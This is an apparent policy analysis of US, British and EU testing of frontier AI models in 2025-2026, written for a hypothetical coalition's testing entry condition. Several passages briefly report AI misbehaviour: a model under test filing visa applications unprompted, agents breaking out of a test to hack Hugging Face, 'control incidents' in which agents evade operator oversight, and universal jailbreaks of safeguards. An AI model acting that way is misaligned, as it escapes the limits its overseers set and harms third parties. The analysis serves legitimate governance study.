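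The agencies had until 1 August to produce the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official who said they had met the deadline. On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia went to Washington to review the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls the version they reviewed the current draft. Forlini could not establish whether it was final, but she reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. It remained unpublished in September.

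Forlini quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. Secrecy and voluntariness are a bad combination here because outsiders cannot judge a voluntary scheme by looking for breaches, since declining to take part is not a breach. They need to know what the scheme asks for and who has agreed to it, and the White House has published neither.

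The secrecy also hides which models the scheme leaves out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, probably need testing before release more than any others, because the developer cannot recall them afterwards. The order does not mention them, so any exemption would be in the unpublished framework, where a candidate could not confirm it. The criteria for trusted partners are just as obscure. The Federation of American Scientists objected in October that companies could not tell what would qualify them for early access, and that nobody outside the agencies could catch errors in the benchmark.

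### Intervention without a rule

In the summer of 2026 the government was much stricter in practice than in its written policy. In June the Commerce Department issued a directive concerning Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models with advanced cyber capabilities, and Anthropic withdrew access to both. Forlini reports that the government placed the models under export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned. The negotiations took weeks.

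Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July.

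In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities like the one the June order had called for. CNBC's sources said the government would also use it to approve which companies could have early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported this alongside a White House official's statement that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. The order provides only for developers to collaborate with the government on choosing partners. If CNBC's sources were right, the government had gained something close to a veto over that choice.

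These interventions are the best evidence against the claim that the United States became lenient with its own companies. The AI Safety Institute could not have held back o1, but in 2026 the government took two models off the market and narrowed the launch of a third. It did so, however, without a published standard. A source told Axios that the White House intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a threshold of sorts, but not one a developer could look up. The practice therefore has very little of what Franck calls determinacy. It is also unclear how much the action against Anthropic relied on testing, since the public accounts do not mention a test result that triggered it.

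A candidate could see the episode as proof that Washington acts when a model looks dangerous, but also as a warning, because the legal tool was designed to restrict foreigners' access and the candidate's companies and hospitals are foreign users.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked these restrictions as too burdensome. On the day CNBC reported the new approvals, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks wrote that the United States would lose the AI race if it bogged itself down while the rest of the world did not play by its rules. He was making the same complaint on behalf of a coalition founder that candidates make about joining, that they must carry a burden their competitors escape.

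### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* lists the executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was at the White House that day but is not on the list, although his company had signed an agreement with CAISI in May.

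The companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their frontier models during training and in use. They would keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and ensure that the company fixed any faults. The safeguards were to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to technical systems, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The promises cover more risks than the June order does, and they also apply during training, which the order barely addresses.

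The accord is voluntary, though the White House calls it "morally binding", and the government does not run the tests. The company chooses the assessor, pays for the work and receives the report. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn, speaking to the Associated Press, asked what role remains for government testers if companies are also encouraged to build their own evaluation teams and hire outsiders. If a founder cited the accord as proof that it meets a testing condition, it would have to accept the same arrangement from a candidate, whose developers could then hire their own auditors too.

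On the same day Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the new term means what the old one means in existing law, according to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The earlier renaming had come with a new mission, but this one seems to have changed only the vocabulary, so a candidate should not read much into it.

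### October to December 2026

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had 120 days to make recommendations on issues including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

The force made its first demand within days. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form, none of which went through. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the news that the administration would require companies to report such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that the force described reporting and fixing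 incidents as a national security obligation, with no mention of enforcement or penalties. In form, this was the closest the administration had come to Biden's reporting duty, but it applied only after something had gone wrong, whereas Biden had asked for test results in every case.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices, written with CAISSI's help, for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. They include limiting an agent's access, building ways to shut it down quickly, and assessing the risks before a training run or evaluation starts. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the agencies' definition of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. The practices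 bring back the subject that Lutnick's list had left out, through guidance on incidents rather than testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards, so the centre had evidently not stopped testing.

The Associated Press put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although far more of the leading developers are American. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting as director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politics could soften the findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and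 money. That is possible, but a candidate that wanted an impartial verdict on an American model would have more reason to share the critics' worry.

The centre takes its instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, so one announcement was enough to change its mission in 2025. Congress could give the centre, or testing in general, a more secure basis in law. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would set out security testing for frontier models. Neither had become law when the Service wrote in July.

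Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, which improved the prospects for legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had drafted with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would also override only less strict state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Separately, a group of business leaders called for the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that carry catastrophic risks, which would add the consequence that the June order lacks.

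These were still plans on 1 December. The new majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. A candidate negotiating with Washington that winter would face a government whose testing depended almost entirely on presidential orders and companies' consent.

### The regime at three dates

The table rates the US testing regime against the entry condition in the hypothetical example above, which required statutory tests of all the main risks 30 days before release. The middle column describes the regime just after the June 2025 renaming.

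| Feature | 2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks covered | Partly: cyber, biological, AI development | Partly: cyber, biological and chemical, but loss of control not on the list | Partly: cyber only under the June order, wider security risks under company agreements |
| Models and developers covered | Partly: two developers | Partly: the same two | Partly: five developers |
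| Timing | Partly: before release, no published minimum | Partly: as in 2024 | Partly: up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Obligation | No: voluntary testing, compulsory reporting of companies' own tests | No: voluntary testing, no reporting duty | No: voluntary testing, a duty to report incidents without stated penalties |
| Consequences of a bad result | No: findings went to the developer | No: no power to delay a release | Partly: a forced withdrawal and a limited launch, without a published rule |
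| Openness | Partly: results published, no public pass mark | Partly: unclassified evaluations, some published | No: classified benchmark, unpublished framework, reports paused |

The United States did not fully meet any part of this term at any of the three dates, which weakens the simple account that a strict founder grew lax. The 2024 regime relied on a young institute that two companies had agreed to help, and a candidate that cited it as the standard Washington later fell below would be overrating it. The double standard would have existed even if Trump had changed nothing.

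Some of these scores are debatable. The obligation row could show a fall between 2024 and 2025, since Biden imposed a real reporting duty and Trump ended it. Someone who counted only written rules would put "no" in the last column for consequences, because the June order disclaims any power to hold a model back. I prefer to score what the government does, but a candidate's lawyers might well prefer to count only written rules, since a power that the White House uses when it chooses gives no assurance about the next model.

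### Did the United States weaken its testing?

The 2025 renaming of the AI Safety Institute as CAISI is weak evidence that the United States loosened its testing. The memoranda stayed in force, and CAISI went on evaluating models and still covered three of the main risks. The new name and the attack on regulation showed other governments that Washington no longer wished to be associated with the word "safety", which may have damaged the standing of the testing condition. The clearest loss to testing in the first half of 2025 was the reporting duty.

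The changes of 2026 went in opposite directions. More companies gave the government access, testers saw models without their safeguards, and officials intervened in releases for the first time. Over the same months, the new scheme concentrated on one risk, control of it passed to intelligence and security agencies, and the public reports stopped. How much narrower the testing became depends on whether CAISI still examines biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. The May announcement refers broadly to national security risks, which would include them, but outsiders cannot confirm this without reports.

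Lutnick justified the 2025 changes by objecting to regulation and censorship and saying he wanted American companies to compete. He did not argue that the tests had failed. When models with strong hacking abilities appeared a year later, the same administration signed more testing agreements and delayed a launch until agencies had examined the model. This suggests that the people with the most testing experience value testing for cyber threats in particular but dislike being bound to it.

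### What official records leave out

The published o1 report gave outsiders enough detail to judge how far to trust it. No comparable account exists for the classified tests. They may be much better than the o1 tests, since the NSA knows a great deal about hacking and can use material too dangerous to publish, or they may be hurried or easy to pass. The count of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show which is true.

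Other basic facts are missing. The White House has not said which developers take part in the framework, how many models the NSA director has designated as covered, or whether a developer has ever refused. NIST says the agreements encourage "voluntary product improvements" but gives no example of a model that a company changed or delayed because of testers' findings. It describes the renegotiated memoranda only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies granted more access in 2026 than in 2024 or won concessions in return.

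Some of this work has to stay secret, but outsiders can still check it. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres assess the standards and that the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already do secure work for the Pentagon and do not depend on developers for money.

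## Official records: British testing, the summits and the Network

The British AI Security Institute has far more money than its American counterpart and publishes more of its findings. No law requires developers to give either body their models. The British institute has a further weakness, because foreign companies own most of the models it tests. In September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to withhold their new models from British testers.

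### The British institute's new name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling elsewhere. One example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

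The institute continued its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. Kyle added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also kept loss of control on the agenda. He cited an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and wrote that some risks might come from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them. The American list of June 2025 did not include loss of control.

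Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, but DSIT (2025), a press release from his own Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called the day's news a "reset". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that critics thought the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied in effect that security had been the institute's subject from the start.

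Hogarth's argument is the stronger one for the testing condition at issue here. A coalition worried about weapons, hacking and loss of control would have asked Britain for the same tests before and after the renaming. But a candidate government that mainly fears models that treat its minorities unfairly, or work badly in its languages, could fairly object that Britain had dropped the tests for those problems and kept the ones Britain itself cared about.

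### Money and published work

The government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. Ministers added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The funding alone gives no sign that Britain has cut back its testing.

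CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models by the time it was published. Other testers can use and check the institute's methods through Inspect, its open-source evaluation software. The institute's main public account of its results is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* sets out the findings. In 2023 models succeeded on under 9% of the cyber tasks the institute rates as apprentice level, and in 2025 on around 50%. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. Models also helped untrained people succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

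The testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so became harder. Finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, took them minutes in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. A developer's safeguards can therefore improve a lot and still fail, which is a reason for a testing condition to specify what result counts as a pass. The institute did not try to specify one, and the department says the report makes no policy recommendations. Because the report covers trends, a candidate can't use it to check whether a particular developer fixed a fault before launch.

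By late 2026 the institute was giving ministers blunter advice. In a letter dated 29 November, it told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the letter the next day, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported, and his office published it that afternoon.

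### The missing law

The Labour Party's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year after taking office, the party had not brought a bill to Parliament. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece by a supporter of such a law, attributed the delay to competing priorities. Over 100 parliamentarians called for stricter rules that December. The department answered that existing regulators already covered the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

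Pressure for legislation grew after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. In a letter of 4 September, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering a new law. Ten days later, a joint committee of MPs and peers called for an AI bill on human rights grounds.

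Burnham responded on 30 November by asking the companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The bill he promised to pass, on cyber security and resilience, covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. It would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but as Downing Street describes it, it would not require AI developers to submit models for testing.

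Companies' promises fill some of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary committee what they would do if the institute or the intelligence agencies warned them that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could stop training or deploying the model, or decide not to release it, if it controlled the model. Lord Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency showed it convincing evidence. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported both answers, and both men's caveat that other firms sometimes run the companies' models on infrastructure the developer doesn't control. So the developer would decide whether the evidence was convincing, and even if it was convinced, it might be unable to switch the model off.

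### How Britain lost access to American models, and got it back

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been "one of only a handful of organisations" to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

That same month, however, American officials imposed export controls on both models after finding a way past their built-in safeguards, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The ban covered every foreign citizen, including those working for American AI companies. The European Commission protested that such measures should not discriminate against partners. In Britain, the Commons science committee concluded that even allies could cut the country off from critical technologies, MLex reported. The Cabinet Office ordered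 an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to vetted American organisations. It described the model as its most advanced for biology and cyber security, two of the subjects the institute most wants to test. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from pre-release testing. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

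Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote about this to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026) had already complained on 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the institute took almost two months to answer MPs' request for a meeting and then proposed a date when they would be away.

In a calm letter, de Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, that the institute talked to Anthropic every day, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had therefore not singled Britain out, but three years of close cooperation had earned British testers no special treatment. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as adding that the institute's "trusted relationships"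 let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", a modest claim because it does not cover every model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received them. A senior official defended it to Politico, saying that the developers were American and that Washington had followed the same policy with every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

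Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September and used the trip to propose a leading role for the institute in global AI safety, according to Bloomberg's story in Business Standard. Trump dismissed global AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

The official's claim that this had always been the policy could be true. British testers had seen Mythos, Fable and Astra before release, but American testers may have gone first each time. The number of models the request kept from Britain is also unclear. Reporters could name only Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models on 22 September, and neither company would comment on the request.

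The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's account that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan said the next day that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so the public cannot tell whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to any other model. Narayan was confident the institute could test the newest models but warned that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister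 says*.

### A founder that tests other people's models

In the autumn of 2026, a decision in Washington weakened Britain's testing for about six weeks, although the British government had just put more effort into testing than ever. A candidate that accused Britain of loosening its own standards would be blaming the wrong state.

The American request was not unreasonable. A model that is good at hacking can help a foreign government attack American systems, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, has said that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. But even a short delay for an ally can use up the time available for testing before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and American testers use all 30 days, the maximum that the June order allows before trusted partners get a model. If British testers have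 to wait, they receive the model on launch day and can't test it before release, even though British policy has not changed.

A British law would have helped only partly. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested frontier models in Britain, and an American company would then have to choose between keeping its British customers and following a request from its own government. Such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain. People in Britain could still be harmed if someone stole or misused the model.

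The government is also trying to make Britain less dependent on foreign AI. It is spending £1.6 billion on British AI companies and hardware, and Narayan has said that the country "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A successful British developer would give the institute one more company's models to test, but would not secure access to anyone else's.

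This affects how a coalition should word its testing condition. If the condition covers only models from a member's own developers, Britain meets it almost automatically, because it has no major independent developer (Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it). If the condition requires a member to test the frontier models its citizens use, Britain and every other candidate need American companies to cooperate. Washington could prevent a state from meeting this second condition and then refuse it membership for failing. The best-funded testing body in the world needed a minister's lobbying to regain its place, and most candidates would have less influence.

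### Britain's plans and the Dumfries House Principles

Britain nevertheless remains an ambitious founder. The government wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to set up a "regulatory coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Burnham hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit that November. He proposed four guardrails for it. The closest to a testing condition is that independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. He also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which would make it easier for a candidate with no testers of its own to comply.

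Burnham has not said whether states would have to meet the guardrails to join. If he makes independent checks a condition of joining, a candidate could point out that British law doesn't require them either. Britain could reply that the companies submit voluntarily and that the arrangement works, but that reply is harder to make after September 2026.

King Charles III has sponsored a separate set of industry commitments. He brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks and published ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace.

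The ten principles include statements that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that power should not go unchecked, that humans must stay accountable when the stakes are ultimate, and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". None of them mentions testing, at least as listed in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). According to the more specific passages beneath them, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", and anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should answer for it. The passages also say that absolute limits on biological weapons, AI systems that copy themselves and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement.

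According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the drafters did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge the text as a failed attempt at one. The text is useful to a coalition because companies whose models would need testing have accepted in writing that some limits are for governments to set. Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles and told the BBC that companies could no longer be left to decide alone what happens.

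### Paris and New Delhi

The third AI summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, days before Kyle renamed the British institute. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed its Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The texts don't give much support to a candidate who cites this as the moment when the founders turned away from safety.

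At Bletchley governments had warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, and at Seoul ministers had agreed to promote outside evaluations. The Paris statement was mostly about access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration. In a short passage on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They did not describe any severe risk or call for models to be tested, so the United States and Britain did not refuse a testing obligation by declining to sign.

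Britain and the United States had nearly opposite reasons for not signing. A British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American reasons have to be inferred mostly from Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

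Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity, and Bengio said that the science required leaders to take the risks much more seriously. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that by refusing to sign, the British government risked its credibility as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI.

The French hosts had widened the agenda on purpose. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, said beforehand that they did not want to talk only about risks when there were real opportunities too. Macron answered the American objection by arguing that AI needed rules to move forward. Both replies are fair, but neither explains why the statement covered energy use and the future of work but left out testing.

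Around that date, the companies did more about frontier risks than the governments did. In Seoul, developers had committed to publish their frameworks for handling severe risks by the Paris summit, and several did so in the weeks before it.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and the United Kingdom as well as China. The two founders could sign because the declaration required so little of them. It was voluntary, dealt mostly with how countries could share in the benefits of AI, and did not call for testing models before release. Testing came up mainly as a question of quality. Companies voluntarily pledged to strengthen evaluations across languages and real-world uses, which matters a great deal in a country with as many languages as India but does little to show whether a model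 can help build a weapon. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his government rejected global governance of AI.

### What Network members owe one another

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also changed its name when its members met in San Diego in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The ten members stayed the same. Britain became Network Coordinator, and the United States had been the first chair.

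Dropping "safety" brought the title into line with the names London and Washington had already chosen for their own bodies. The new title also described the members' work fairly accurately. After their trial on Llama 3.1 in 2024, they ran two more joint exercises in 2025, with Singapore's institute playing a leading part. In one they tested whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages, and in the other they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks. The testers learned a good deal about method, but participation was voluntary and members did not use the exercises to decide whether a model should go on sale.

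The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the Network's members agree, including that evaluators should set clear objectives, report their uncertainty, make their work repeatable in principle, and consider different languages and cultures. It leaves open whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Without one, two states could run excellent tests and still disagree about what the results mean for safety.

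The guidance that the members completed in Seoul in July 2026 covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping proper logs. The French institute published advice alongside it on working with limited resources. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should first ask which decision their work will inform and what result would change the next step. This is good advice, but under a voluntary regime those questions often have no answer, because nobody has promised to do anything in particular after a bad result.

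None of the published texts obliges a member to test its own companies' models, share results or give another member access. In September 2026, the United States asked its companies to withhold models from Britain, which coordinates the Network, and this broke no Network rule. The Seoul declaration on which the Network rests mentions "reciprocity", but Britain could appeal only to goodwill. A candidate that joined the Network now would share colleagues and methods with other members, with no further rights or obligations.

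### The European Union's binding duties

The European Union is the only member of the Network that has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required them to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

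The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure common when Belfield wrote. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and deliberately attack it to find its faults. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

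In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice detailing how developers can comply with the Act. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the market, and must normally bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

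The EU's arrangement differs from the British institute's. EU law requires companies to test their own models properly. The Commission can examine a model itself, but it doesn't routinely do so before release, and developers don't need its approval to launch.

The EU has a law to show candidates but has barely begun to enforce it. The Commission's powers over these models started on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the powers were four months old, so a case that officials opened on the first day would probably still be running.

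### Scores for Britain and the EU

The table rates both regimes in late 2026 against the same hypothetical entry term as before, which required statutory tests of all the main risks 30 days before release, a power to delay the launch, and public criteria and results.

| Feature | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks covered | Yes: cyber, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control | Yes: the same risks and others, under the code |
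| Models and developers covered | Partly: leading American models, but Mythos 5.1 withheld before launch | Yes: every model above the threshold on the EU market |
| Timing | Partly: before release, no guaranteed minimum | Partly: risk report due by launch, no 30-day period |
| Obligation | No: voluntary agreements | Yes: a statute |
| Consequences of a bad result | No: the developer decides | Partly: the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but approves nothing in advance |
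| Openness | Partly: public methods and trends, no pass mark | Partly: public rules, reports mostly confidential |

The EU meets three of the six requirements, Britain one and the United States none. Much of the EU's lead depends on counting companies' own tests. If the coalition required a government body to examine the model, the EU would drop to "partly" on at least two rows, and Britain would look like the more serious tester despite having no law. Founders who want to look good have a reason to choose the definition that suits them, so a candidate should ask for the definition before arguing about anyone's record.

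The EU is also in the best position to answer a charge of hypocrisy, since its duties bind the French developer Mistral on the same terms as OpenAI. But these duties are less of a burden on the EU than they would be on the United States, because most of the companies that must comply are American.

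## Observed behaviour: what other governments have said and joined

On several public occasions in the autumn of 2026, officials from Rwanda, Kenya, India, Singapore and China complained about who makes the rules for AI or who is able to apply them. None of them is reported to have accused the United States or Britain of demanding tests from others that it does not require at home. The simplest explanation is that neither founder has yet made testing a condition of joining anything, so there has been no such demand to call hypocritical. But a few reported speeches cannot show how common the accusation is, and governments may have made it in private.

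A state that resents a founder's double standard could demand that the founder meet the same testing condition, set up testing without the founder, or join a group that does not ask for testing. Governments did all three in 2026, although they gave reasons other than the double standard.

### Complaints about capacity and voice

Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, raised the subject of testing at a discussion during the United Nations General Assembly in September. He described AI companies discussing standards in one room and governments competing over the technology negotiating in another, while the countries outside would still have to live with the results. He said most states could not assess a frontier model and would not be able to for years, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial", according to KT Press' *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not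 Build AI* (2026).

This complaint would stand even if the founders tested every model perfectly. A testing condition that covered imported models would still shut Rwanda out, because it has no laboratory and would need money, trained staff or somebody else's facilities to do the testing. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, said at the same event that African countries did not each need a frontier model, but did need enough technical and institutional capacity to make meaningful choices about the technology they use. Kenya has belonged to the Network since 2024, so membership has apparently not been enough to provide that capacity.

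India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged developing countries to use the platforms they already have so that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", as Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* reported. He also wanted them to share AI tools they had built. He did not discuss testing in the reported remarks.

Singapore came closest to demanding equal terms. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly for rigorous testing and evaluation before deployment, under rules that everyone would understand in the same way, as drivers in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore all understand traffic lights. He added that a lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, not just those with "the most advanced models, the deepest pockets or the largest set of armaments" (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A candidate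 could easily use this speech to accuse the founders of hypocrisy, since common rules should also bind the states with the most advanced models. However, Balakrishnan named no offender, and Singapore works closely with both founders.

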